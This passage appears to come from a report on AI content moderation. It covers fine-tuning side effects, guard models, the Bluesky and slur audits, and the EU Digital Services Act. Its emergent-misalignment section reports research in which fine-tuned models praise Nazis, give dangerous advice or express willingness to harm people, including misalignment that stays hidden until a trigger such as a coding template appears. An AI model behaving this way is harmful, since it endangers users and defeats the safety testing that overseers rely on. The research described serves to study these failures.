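The 61 mixed examples worked about as well as the full set, which is the basis for Meta's claim that reinforcement learning can be 100 times as data-efficient as supervised fine-tuning. The advantage formula helps explain this result, because the model learns nothing from the accuracy score when every answer gets the same one. *GuardReasoner-Omni* also keeps only examples with mixed answers for this stage of training.

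But the numbers contain an error. Liu and colleagues count 76 examples with only wrong answers, 61 mixed and 566 all-correct, which add up to 703, but they give the total as 677. They also give 601 as the total for the mixed and all-correct examples, which should be 627. Both totals would be right if there were 35 mixed examples, or 540 all-correct ones. They also write that removing the all-wrong examples consistently improved performance, but in their table F1 falls slightly, from 0.87 to 0.86.

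A deployer could use the same idea to reduce the amount of labelling it needs. It could run the model several times on each unlabelled post and send experts only the posts that get different answers. But like a comparison of retrained models, this would miss the posts that the model always gets wrong.

### How much the results depend on the settings

Some of the largest differences in Meta's results come from technical settings such as batch size. On the first task, recall at 90% precision was 0.18 with 128 samples per update, 0.81 with 1,024 and 0.85 with 2,048. A deployer that copied the method with a small batch could get a nearly useless model and wrongly blame its labels or its policy.

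The number of answers per prompt mattered almost as much. The first task's score rose from 0.17 with 8 answers to 0.65 with 64, then fell to 0.55 with 128. The second task's score changed much less, from 0.53 to 0.64. Generating 64 answers for every example and having a judge model read each one takes a lot of computation, so the method partly replaces labelling costs with computing costs.

These settings may also explain why Qwen3 8B has an F1 of 0.61 on the first task in the reward comparison but 0.87 in the filtering experiment. Liu and colleagues do not explain the difference.

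They also do not report changing a policy after training to see whether the decisions changed to match, so the results are evidence about accuracy and consistency, not steerability.

Other researchers can't repeat the experiments, because Meta has not named the three tasks or released the data. The sample prompt includes an account's name, biography and follower count, and one rubric compares profile pictures, so at least one task may involve impersonation. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* reports that its systems for detecting adult sexual solicitation caught more than twice as much violating content as people did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Outsiders can't tell whether Meta trained those systems by reinforcement learning. The Oversight Board's *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* calls for more assessment of the company's AI moderation,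 openness about the findings, and independent oversight.

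## Fine-tuning that changes more than was intended

Meta retrained moderation models on a few hundred examples. OpenAI found that an even smaller set could change how a general-purpose model writes about sensitive subjects. *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (Solaiman and Dennison, 2021) describes fine-tuning versions of GPT-3 on 80 questions, each with a carefully written answer of 40 to 340 words.

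The researchers chose eight topics, including violence, health and injustice, and wrote down the position the model should take on each. On human characteristics, for example, it should oppose unhealthy standards of beauty, so a professional writer answered "What makes a person beautiful?" along those lines. Only ten of the 80 questions targeted topics on which the model had done badly. The other 70 covered broader subjects, such as why San Francisco doesn't build more housing.

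The test in OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021) had 40 questions, five per topic, and each model answered every question three times, giving 120 samples per model size. Three people rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the stated position, without knowing which model had written it. The fine-tuned models scored significantly higher than the originals on every topic, and the gain was largest for the biggest models. They also had lower toxicity scores. A control model trained on passages from books and Wikipedia fell in between on toxicity, so training on well-written text probably explains part of that improvement. On 18 tests of arithmetic and other abilities, the largest model stayed within 3% of its original accuracy.

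The training set contained nothing similar to 34 of the 40 test questions. Solaiman and Dennison suggest that the model was extrapolating from text it had read in its original training. That would explain why so few examples had such a large effect, but it would also mean that the examples don't determine how far the effect extends. One unwanted change was that the fine-tuned models stopped producing derogatory words about Jewish people but began to associate them with intelligence, which is another stereotype.

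### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on harmful answers in one area can likewise make its answers harmful in others. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the answers included no warning about the flaw. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. It sometimes praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice or expressed a willingness to harm people. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment.

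The rate of misaligned answers depends on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the 20% rate comes from eight questions that Betley's team selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) directly compares Llama-3.3-70B before and after fine-tuning on risky financial advice. Its rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%.

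Betley's team also trained models on two control datasets, which *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises. One contained secure code, and the other contained insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. Neither produced the effect in the original tests. The educational data are the more informative control because they suggest that insecure code isn't enough by itself. The effect seemed to depend on giving the code to someone who hadn't asked for it.

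Many models don't show the effect consistently. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models showed it in both training runs, and those two had more than 200 billion parameters each. When they trained the open models on reckless medical advice instead, all 12 scored as misaligned on their benchmark. But that benchmark includes questions about harm and safety, so a model that had learned only to be reckless about health might also have scored badly.

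Misalignment is also hard to measure. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites a finding that the measured rate changes substantially when researchers apply a different judge or threshold to the same answers. The paper adds that the usual score can't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability.

### Why the lesson might spread

One explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a character the model could already imitate. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning. One feature that grew stronger was normally active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding this "toxic persona" feature to the original model made it misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment.

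On this account, strengthening a character who gives bad advice lowers the training loss because it makes the bad training answers more probable, but that character also behaves badly in other situations. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Steering a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in a normal model. As with the earlier edits for truthfulness, though, a successful intervention doesn't prove that training worked through the same feature.

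Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the persona account is incomplete. They measured how far each test prompt was from the training data in the model's activations before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data tended to draw more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that were only instructed to act evil showed no such consistent pattern.

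The form of the data also mattered. Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, and code as advice, while keeping the content, and this cut misalignment by 52.5% on average. They also took the direction associated with misalignment in a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice. Misalignment in the medical-advice model rose from 4.5% to 15.3%, which is hard to explain if both models had learned the same evil character.

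Both explanations could be partly right, since a persona feature might be most active on prompts that resemble the training data. Li and colleagues used a model to rate harmfulness, and its ratings correlated with human ones at only 0.60. But Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that activations before fine-tuning predicted how aligned the answers would be afterwards. If this also holds for moderation, a deployer with access to the activations could use them to choose which unrelated posts to test.

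Schreiber and Goldstein attach more importance to the length of training. Misalignment from insecure code usually appeared after the model had learned most of the task. In five of the seven training runs that became misaligned, stopping early avoided the problem and kept at least 90% of the task performance. OpenAI's customers can't stop GPT-4o's training partway, but using 3% of the default learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance. Early stopping did not work for the medical data, where the model learned the task and the misalignment together.

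### How much corrective training it takes

Initial results suggested that the damage was easy to undo. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code with 120 examples of secure code, its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, lowered the score to 0.5% in the same number of steps. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) likewise found little misalignment left after corrective training for most pairings of bad and good data.

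Part of the apparent recovery may come from superficial features of the data. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a Qwen model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. Its misalignment fell sharply after only 40 safe examples and stayed low even when they trained it on risky advice again. But they noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and renewed training on risky advice made the model misaligned again.

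Corrective training can also hide the problem. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The models could appear normal on the standard questions, but they gave misaligned answers again when asked to respond with a Python string, a format that resembled the insecure code they were first trained on.

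Mixing good and bad data from the start had a similar result. With 20% insecure code in the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the ordinary questions, but to 22.3% when the prompt included a coding template. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data were fish recipes with poisonous ingredients, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip.

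GPT-4.1 trained on the educational control dataset also showed significant misalignment when the test prompts contained cues from the training prompts. The original control had therefore removed the effect only for prompts without those cues.

Anyone deploying a moderation model therefore needs to test it on more than typical posts. If the forum discovers that a batch of its training labels was wrong, it should also test the corrected model on posts that share the batch's topic, format and wording.

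### Guard models and single labels

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety behaviour even when the training data are harmless. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reviews earlier work in which fine-tuning on innocuous, general-purpose data made models less likely to refuse harmful requests. One study it cites found that examples containing lists, bullet points or mathematics weakened safety the most.

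Guard models screen what users send to an AI system. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three of them, each on 2,000 harmless examples of instructions and answers. They then gave each model 20 harmful prompts and searched its responses for words of refusal. They also repeated the training with a penalty for changing the activations that separate harmful from harmless prompts.

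| Refusal rate | Original | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.0-2B | 85% | 0% | 75% |
| WildGuard | 35% | 5% | 20% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 5% | 15% | 25% |

The test is poorly suited to these models. Llama Guard normally answers "safe" or "unsafe", so searching for refusals is a poor measure of its accuracy, and its change from 5% to 15% is a difference of only two prompts. After fine-tuning, none of Granite Guardian's responses could be classified, and the measured distance between its harmful and harmless activations was exactly zero. Training may simply have broken the model, which a deployer would notice quickly.

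WildGuard's partial failure would be easier to miss. In a larger test, the share of harmful requests that got past it rose from 9.2% to 17.1% after ordinary fine-tuning, and fell to 3.6% after fine-tuning with the penalty.

None of this training taught the guard models a new policy, so we can only infer that a policy update would do similar damage. The loss of resistance to user instructions in gpt-oss-safeguard is closer to the case of a policy update, because OpenAI fine-tuned those models to apply policies.

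Harmful lessons from fine-tuning have less room to spread in a moderation model that outputs one label than in a chatbot, because a model that can only output 0 or 1 can't recommend fraud. Its training can also be safer, because a loss calculated only on the label never rewards the model for writing the abusive text in the post. In *Attribute Controlled Fine-tuning for Large Language Models*, Meng, Mehrabi and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-7B on a collection of toxic comments with and without this restriction. Training it to predict the comments as well as the labels raised the toxicity of its own writing from 0.315 to 0.344. Training it on the labels alone left the figure almost unchanged at 0.314 and made the model slightly better at classifying comments.

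The protection probably comes from the restricted output, not from how little information a label carries. Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment by reinforcement learning, even though each answer received only a score. Those models wrote whole answers, so they could still learn a bad way of writing.

An unintended change in a single-label model would appear as wrong decisions under other rules. Suppose the forum trained its model on a hundred posts by sellers that were mislabelled "allowed". The model might learn that posts selling medicines are allowed, or it might learn to excuse violations in general, and then it would miss more harassment. Li and colleagues' results suggest that training on one rule could easily affect decisions under others, because posts in the same format probably produce similar activations in the model.

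*DataShield* (2026) found that after harmless fine-tuning, chat models still separated harmful from harmless prompts internally, but had become more willing to comply. This is somewhat reassuring for moderation, because a classifier only needs to separate harmful from harmless content. A moderation model that writes out its reasoning is closer to a chatbot, so fine-tuning can change it in more unwanted ways.

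### Penalising distance during training

A deployer can try to limit side effects by adding a penalty to the training loss. In Meng and colleagues' method, an automatic check decides whether each output is acceptable, for example whether a toxicity classifier passes it. Let Q be the set of all output distributions that satisfy the check as often as the developer requires. The model's own distribution is p, and training minimises:

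L = L_text + λ · min KL(p ‖ q), over all q in Q

The first term is the ordinary loss on the training text. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. The second term is the distance from the model to the nearest distribution that satisfies the constraint, and λ sets its weight.

To find the nearest distribution, the method multiplies the probability of each possible next token by the chance that the finished text will be acceptable if that token is used. Suppose the model is describing a group of neighbours and gives "friendly" a probability of 0.7 and an insult 0.3. A smaller helper model estimates that the finished text will pass the check 90% of the time after "friendly" and 10% after the insult. The products are 0.63 and 0.03, which become about 0.95 and 0.05 when rescaled to add up to 1. The penalty moves the model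 towards those values. The helper has to learn new estimates as the model changes, so the method updates both at the same time.

Meng and colleagues tested it on Llama-7B with two sets of prompts that tend to lead to toxic text. The first column gives the average Perspective API score, and the second gives the share of outputs that a classifier labelled toxic.

| Method | Toxicity score | Toxic outputs |
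|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.315 | 23.0% |
| Adjusting probabilities while generating | 0.289 | 14.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.269 | 12.3% |
| Constraint-based fine-tuning | 0.261 | 10.9% |

The same two classifiers provided the check during training and scored the test, so some of the gain may come from the model learning what they fail to detect. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that the model could learn shortcuts from a poor check.

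They also added a second penalty, which kept the model close to its original behaviour on general text. With both penalties, toxic outputs fell to 14.2%, while accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell from 35.1% to 33.9%. Without the second penalty, toxic outputs fell slightly further, to 13.6%, but accuracy dropped to 30.4%. Removing toxic text from the training data hardly helped, leaving toxic outputs at 21.9%.

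The second penalty is more useful for moderation. The forum could train its model on new labels for posts about medicines and penalise any change in its decisions on other posts. If the original model gave a harassing post a 0.9 probability of violating the rules, the penalty would be about 0.002 for moving it to 0.88, but about 0.31 for moving it to 0.6. However, the penalty also discourages changes that would correct the original model's mistakes on those other posts.

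Later methods differ mainly in what they keep from changing during fine-tuning and how strictly they do so. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) adjusts the strength of the penalty during training. In its tests on five models, ordinary fine-tuning on 300 harmful examples made more than 96% of harmful requests succeed, while the adaptive penalty kept the rate close to its starting level. A penalty can still fail if training continues, and *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a case in which misalignment returned on a second pass through the data despite a penalty on misalignment features. Its own method completely blocks changes along the chosen directions, and the misalignment did not return after a second pass.

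Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, work out how much a model can gain for a given departure from the original. They consider a model π that maximises its average reward minus λ times its KL divergence from the original model π₀. At the optimum, the gain in average reward is exactly:

gain = λ · [KL(π ‖ π₀) + KL(π₀ ‖ π)]

They also show that a quality training did not reward changes only to the extent that it already correlated, among the original model's answers to the same prompt, with a weight that grows with the reward. If polite answers were already longer, for example, rewarding politeness would tend to lengthen the answers. A developer could estimate such side effects before training by sampling from the original model. However, the formula assumes that training reaches the optimum, and the reinforcement learning methods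 in their experiments fell well short of it.

For a yes-or-no decision, Pinsker's inequality limits the effect of any training method. The probability of flagging a given post can change by at most √(KL/2), so a KL divergence of 0.02 on that post allows a change of no more than 10 percentage points. An average over many posts gives much weaker protection. If the average divergence over 1,000 posts were 0.02, the model could have reversed its decision on 11 of them, from a flag probability of 0.9 to 0.1, and left the others almost unchanged.

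## Outside tests on Bluesky posts and reclaimed slurs

The developers of CoPE and gpt-oss-safeguard ran most of the tests behind their claims that these models follow a written policy. In 2026, two academic teams published audits of moderation models they had not built. One team used posts from the social network Bluesky, and the other used posts containing slurs that some members of the targeted groups have adopted for themselves.

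### Four thousand posts from Bluesky

Bluesky publishes its users' posts and the labels its moderation service applies to them, so outsiders can check its decisions. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, collected four groups of 1,000 posts, many with images.

| Group | Source | Judged unsafe by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Random | All posts from March to December 2025 | 2.7% |
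| Moderated | Posts that Bluesky had labelled, spread evenly over nine labels | 83.7% |
| Near-moderated | Unlabelled posts that closely resembled the moderated ones | 34.6% |
| Safe | Posts from verified organisations | 0% |

Two of the researchers labelled every post separately, using Bluesky's published definitions, and a third settled the remaining disagreements. A post counted as unsafe if any label fitted it, including labels for adult content that Bluesky allows. They judged each post without the conversation around it, and no expert moderators took part. Agreement was good overall (kappa 0.81), but the two annotators at first disagreed about 31 of the random posts, more than the 27 the team finally judged unsafe. Other annotators could easily have produced different correct answers.

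### Giving the models the policy

In the first approach, Majumdar and colleagues put Bluesky's policy in the prompt, divided into three parts. The labels define each category in a sentence. The rationale is the community guidelines, which set out the principles behind moderation. The enforcement details list what falls under a label and what is exempt, such as crude language aimed at a situation rather than a person. Bluesky doesn't publish its moderators' rules, so the researchers wrote most of these details with a language model's help, using the documentation of Hive, the commercial image classifier that Bluesky uses.

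When given only the labels, the models flagged far more random posts than the annotators had. Adding the rationale helped some models, particularly the Qwen models. Adding the enforcement details raised F1 for every model, by up to 25%, and roughly halved the share of posts flagged. Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 gave the same answer on about 95% of the random posts regardless of how much of the policy they received. But when fewer than 3% of posts are unsafe, changed answers on the other 5% can determine whether a model is usable.

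The table gives results on the random posts, with Bluesky's policy in the prompt unless stated otherwise.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Bluesky's own system | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
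| Llama Guard 4 with its built-in policy | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Shieldstral | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.13 |

Gemini's F1 of 0.60 is nearly three times that of Bluesky's system, but the comparison probably depends on only 24 unsafe posts, since all the recall figures are multiples of 1/24. If so, Gemini found 16 of them and wrongly flagged 13 safe posts, while Bluesky's system labelled three of the unsafe ones.

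Even the figure of three is doubtful, because Bluesky's flag rate for the random posts is 0.3% in one of the study's tables and 0.6% in another. In a companion audit, *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, an overlapping team (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) also judged 27 of 1,000 random posts unsafe, but found that Bluesky had labelled six of them. That would give Bluesky's system an F1 of about 0.36, and Gemini's score would be less than double that.

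According to Singh and colleagues, Bluesky labels sexual and graphic images automatically, usually within seconds, but people apply the labels for rudeness, intolerance and threats, mostly after a user has reported the post. The median delay for "rude" was 8.4 days. All six labelled posts in their random sample had automatic labels. Bluesky had labelled none of the 17 unsafe posts in the categories that people handle, probably because no moderator had seen most of them. Part of Gemini's advantage therefore comes from reading every post.

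A platform could run enough processors to check every new post. Gemma 4 processed about 49 posts with text and images per minute on one data-centre processor. Bluesky (2026) counted 1.41 billion new posts in 2025, or about 2,700 a minute, which would take around 55 such processors at average load. The errors would be harder to manage. If Gemini wrongly flagged 13 posts in every 1,000, that would be about 18 million a year.

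Bluesky could also catch more unsafe posts with the controls it already has. Singh and colleagues examined 36 unsafe images that its automatic system had missed. In 22 cases Hive had detected something relevant, but its score was below Bluesky's threshold. In the other 14, Hive gave a high score to a category that none of Bluesky's rules used. Lower thresholds and extra rules would catch some of these posts, but would also produce more wrong flags.

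### Giving the models past decisions

The second approach gave the models only the label definitions, ten posts Bluesky placed under each label, and ten safe posts. Gemini did about as well as with the full policy (an F1 of 0.59). Gemma 4 found 22 of the 24 unsafe posts instead of 16, but wrongly flagged so many more posts that its F1 fell from 0.52 to 0.47.

Typical cases of each label made the best examples. Choosing the past cases most similar to the new post worked much worse, and across ten models the share of safe posts wrongly flagged rose from 13.6% to 28.7%. One likely reason is that the safe examples came from verified organisations. A model judging a sarcastic reply would see sarcastic replies that broke the rules and press releases that didn't, but no harmless sarcasm. Similar past cases had helped the decision model Jev on Reddit rules, so a deployer using this method should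 probably include permitted posts that look like violations.

Examples also cost more. Running Gemini on all 4,000 posts cost $113 with typical examples and $41 with the full policy, while GPT-5.6 cost $2,001 and $63. Google's filter also blocked some prompts before Gemini could answer them, including 11.4% of those for moderated posts in the tests with examples. A deployer can't rely on a commercial model for explicit material if the provider refuses to process it.

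Past decisions can also serve as training data, but neither audit tested a model fine-tuned on a platform's own decisions. Bluesky applied 15.7 million labels to posts in 2025, which is plenty for fine-tuning, and a model trained on them might outperform every system in the table. It would also learn Bluesky's mistakes. The researchers disagreed with the labels on about one in six of the labelled posts they checked, though for replies they often lacked context that Bluesky's moderators may have had.

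### Safety models used as they come

Llama Guard 4 did badly with its built-in policy. It flagged 15% of the posts from verified organisations, all of which the annotators considered safe. Meta designed it to screen chatbot prompts and replies, so this test was outside its intended use.

Giving the fine-tuned model Bluesky's policy improved its results. On the random posts, the reported rates imply that wrong flags fell from about 104 to 62, while it caught 12 unsafe posts instead of 10. Wrong flags on the organisations' posts fell to 4.5%. Because the model still did worse than Llama 4 Scout, a general-purpose model from the same family, Majumdar and colleagues conclude that it is hard to steer. But a model can be steerable and still inaccurate, and the new policy did move this model's decisions in the right direction. Scout is also much larger, so fine-tuning may not explain the whole gap.

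Shieldstral, a safety model that Mistral trained to accept different policies, flagged a third of the random posts. The test may have made it look worse than it is. The researchers asked it ten questions about each post, one per label, and counted the post as flagged if any answer scored above 0.5, so every harmless post had ten chances to be flagged. A higher threshold might have improved the result considerably. Shieldstral is also much smaller than the Mistral model it was tested against, with 3 billion parameters rather than 24 billion.

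### The same word as an attack and a greeting

A slur can attack a group, but members of that group may also use it among themselves to express pride or affection, which linguists call reclaimed use. Hate speech policies generally prohibit attacks on people because of who they are, so a model that applies such a policy should flag the attacks and allow the reclaimed uses. A model that reacts only to the word will flag both, much as the neighbourhood forum's model flagged anyone who wrote "sells" near the name of a medicine.

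*Policy Over Purpose* used this contrast to test four general-purpose models and four moderation systems, with Perspective API for comparison. Its 300 posts contain slurs for Black people (the n-word), gay men (the f-word) and women (the b-word), with 100 posts for each slur. The posts come from *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), for which Chance, Pattichis and colleagues recruited annotators from the groups concerned and asked them to assume that each post's author belonged to the same group. By majority vote, the annotators judged about 59% of the posts to be reclaimed uses.

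The annotators often disagreed. Their agreement, measured on a scale like kappa's, was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.06 for the n-word. Some of the models' apparent errors on the n-word may therefore be defensible readings of posts the annotators disagreed about.

None of the policy definitions quoted in the audit mentions reclaimed slurs. Llama Guard 3 prohibits content that demeans or dehumanises people, which should allow friendly uses. ShieldGemma's policy prohibits racial slurs but allows positive references to a protected group, so a reclaimed slur could fall under either clause. OpenAI's moderation service has categories for hate and harassment. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, has a category for toxic language but doesn't define it, and doesn't report which category led to a decision.

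The models agreed poorly with the annotators, with kappa ranging from −0.10 to 0.30 over all three slurs. For the n-word, almost every model did worse than chance. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use. Llama Guard 3 put reclaimed and hostile uses in the same category, almost always hate. Neither kind of model was consistently better. The models did best on the b-word, which people outside the targeted group also use widely, and worst on the n-word, so Black users would bear most of the wrongful removals.

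The models' written reasons covered how a slur harms its target more fully than how a community uses it. They mentioned LGBTQ people unprompted for the f-slur, but for the n-word they referred to "communities" without naming Black people until the instructions mentioned group membership.

### What an added instruction changed

The researchers then gave the general-purpose models a longer prompt, which defined reclaimed and derogatory use and asked the model to assume that the author belonged to the group. The audit calls this steering, but it changes only the text. The new prompt improved F1 for GPT-4o and Gemma 2 and lowered it for Llama 3.1 and WildChat, an older chat model. Most of the changed decisions were corrections for Gemma 2 but new errors for Llama 3.1 and WildChat.

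The original prompt left out the assumption about the author that the annotators had worked under. Some of the improvement may therefore come from giving the models that assumption, rather than from the definitions.

The models' explanations changed more uniformly than their decisions. Words from the definitions appeared in explanations for both answers, and "reclamatory" became one of the most characteristic words in explanations of why a slur was derogatory. The audit treats this as evidence that the models were restating the definitions without using them to tell posts apart. That may be right, but a model that applied the definition correctly would also write that a use was "not reclamatory", and the word counts don't show whether "not" came before the word.

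ShieldGemma provides the clearest test because it outputs the probability of a violation. The researchers added a sentence to its policy stating that reclaimed language is not a violation. Ideally, this would lower the probability for reclaimed uses and leave it unchanged for derogatory ones.

| Average change in probability | Reclaimed uses | Derogatory uses |
|---|---|---|
| All three slurs | −0.13 | −0.06 |
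| n-word | −0.15 | −0.13 |
| b-word | −0.02 | −0.05 |

For the n-word, the sentence had almost the same effect on attacks as on friendly uses, and for the b-word it affected attacks more. Most of the overall selectivity probably came from the f-word. A deployer could get a similar effect by raising the threshold, but the audit did not compare the two.

ShieldGemma's F1 nevertheless rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest improvement the audit describes. This is less impressive than it looks because the audit scores the models on finding reclaimed uses, which are the majority. A model that never flagged anything would get an F1 of about 0.74, and any change that makes a model flag less will tend to raise the score, even if it lets attacks through.

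The audit gave Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard no added instruction and says they can't be steered. That claim is too strong for Llama Guard, since deployers can replace its policy in the prompt, as Majumdar and colleagues did with the newer version. The results for OpenAI's moderation service are also hard to interpret, because the audit reports written explanations from it, although the service normally returns only scores.

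### Whether the right decisions change

*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) measures steerability as the share of decisions that flip when the policy changes. That figure alone can mislead a deployer. Suppose the forum bans requests for medicines, and 40 of its 1,000 test posts should now become violations. One model changes its decision on 36 of those 40 and on 48 other posts. A second model changes its decision on 4 of the 40 and on 80 others. Both flip 8.4% of their decisions, but only the first has mostly learned the new rule. The deployer has to count correct and incorrect changes separately.

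By that standard, the Bluesky results are fairly encouraging. Adding enforcement details removed more wrong flags than correct ones, and changing Llama Guard's policy reduced wrong flags without losing correct ones. In the slur audit, the added sentence lowered ShieldGemma's scores for both attacks and friendly uses. The longer prompt helped some general-purpose models and harmed others.

The type of rule probably explains much of the difference. A model can check for blood or underwear by looking at the image, but whether a slur is friendly often depends on who wrote it, and the post may not show that. A deployer could give the model any relevant information it has about the author or the conversation, though neither audit tested this. The slur audit also used GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, which are much older than Gemini 3.5 and Gemma 4, and newer models might follow the same instruction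 better.

The Bluesky audit also varied how much of the policy the models received, but it didn't reverse any rule. Its good F1 scores therefore don't guarantee that the models would adapt if Bluesky changed its rule on, say, artistic nudity. *PolicyShiftGuard* found that image models that recognise risky content often fail to change their decision when a different policy applies to the same image.

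### Replacing Perspective API

Many deployers now have to choose a new model. Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective API, will shut the service down after 31 December 2026 and will not offer direct help with migration (*Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*). Perspective was free and covered 18 languages. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, and its users included the *New York Times* and Vox Media.

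The Perspective shutdown removes a tool with well-known faults. It was among the weaker systems in the slur audit. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that it over-flagged reclaimed slurs and African-American English. Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. Deployers could choose a threshold and an attribute such as "insult" or "threat", but they couldn't give it a policy.

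Deployers also can't reuse their old thresholds with a replacement, because a Perspective score of 0.7 has no fixed equivalent on another model's scale. Before the service closes, a deployer can score a sample of its own posts with Perspective and save the results. The deployer can then see which decisions a new model would change and have people label those posts. It also needs human labels on some posts that neither system flags, to find violations that both miss.

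Hartmann and colleagues find problems with the obvious replacements. Detoxify, an open classifier, covers seven languages and uses Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but its categories are fixed and OpenAI can change the model behind it, as Google did with Perspective. When researchers rescored one collection of text with a later version of Perspective, about 10,000 items changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way. Models with downloadable weights, such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, avoid this problem because a deployer can keep the same version indefinitely, along with a dated copy of each policy prompt.

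## What European law requires of automated moderation

The audits of Bluesky and of reclaimed slurs relied on data that outsiders could collect. In the European Union, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires platforms to disclose some information themselves, by explaining individual moderation decisions and publishing figures on how well their automated tools perform. The act has applied in full since February 2024.

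### Reasons, complaints and error rates

Under Article 17, a service that removes or demotes a post, stops payments or suspends an account must send the user a statement of reasons. The statement must give the facts behind the decision, identify the law or rule the content broke and explain why, disclose any use of automated tools, and list the ways to challenge the decision. Services don't have to send a statement for bulk commercial spam.

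In the inhaler case, the neighbourhood forum might write: "An automated system found that your post offers a prescription medicine for sale, which our rules prohibit." The member would see at once that this is wrong and could say so. But the notice doesn't mention that the word "sells" near a medicine's name raised the model's score. Article 17 requires the forum to give the grounds for its decision, but not to explain faithfully what happened inside the model.

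In *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, a report for the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, Wisniak (2025) suggests that language models could help platforms write these notices. This might make the notices more specific, but it could also make a mistake more persuasive if the model writes its reasons to fit a label it has already chosen, as Meta's model apparently did.

Article 20 of the Digital Services Act gives users at least six months to complain to the platform about a moderation decision, free of charge. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform left it up. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on complaints, and the platform may not rely on automated tools alone to make them. The original moderation decision can still be fully automated.

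The article doesn't specify how much the staff must do, and a reviewer who approves the model's answer after a few seconds adds little protection. Drecksler (2026) reports that TikTok had 3,738 human moderators covering the EU in the first half of 2026, down from 6,354 in October 2024. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review.

Article 15 of the Digital Services Act requires an annual report that includes "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated tools. Article 42 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to report twice a year and to break these indicators down by official language. Neither article sets a minimum level of accuracy.

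Small companies are exempt from the reporting and complaint duties but not from Article 17, so if a small company ran the forum, it would have to give the member a reason but would not have to publish an error rate.

### What the platforms reported

Article 15 does not specify how to measure "accuracy". Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, argued that regulators should read it as precision and recall. Low precision means a platform is removing lawful speech, and low recall means illegal content such as hate speech stays up. A filter they built from ten keywords classified nearly 95% of 1.7 million news comments correctly but found only a third of the toxic ones.

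*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) requires platforms to report all three figures, in a template that became compulsory in July 2025. Platforms must justify their choice of indicators, but the instructions don't specify how to sample the content or who decides the correct label.

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the first reports to use the template, which cover July to December 2025. Some of the overall figures follow.

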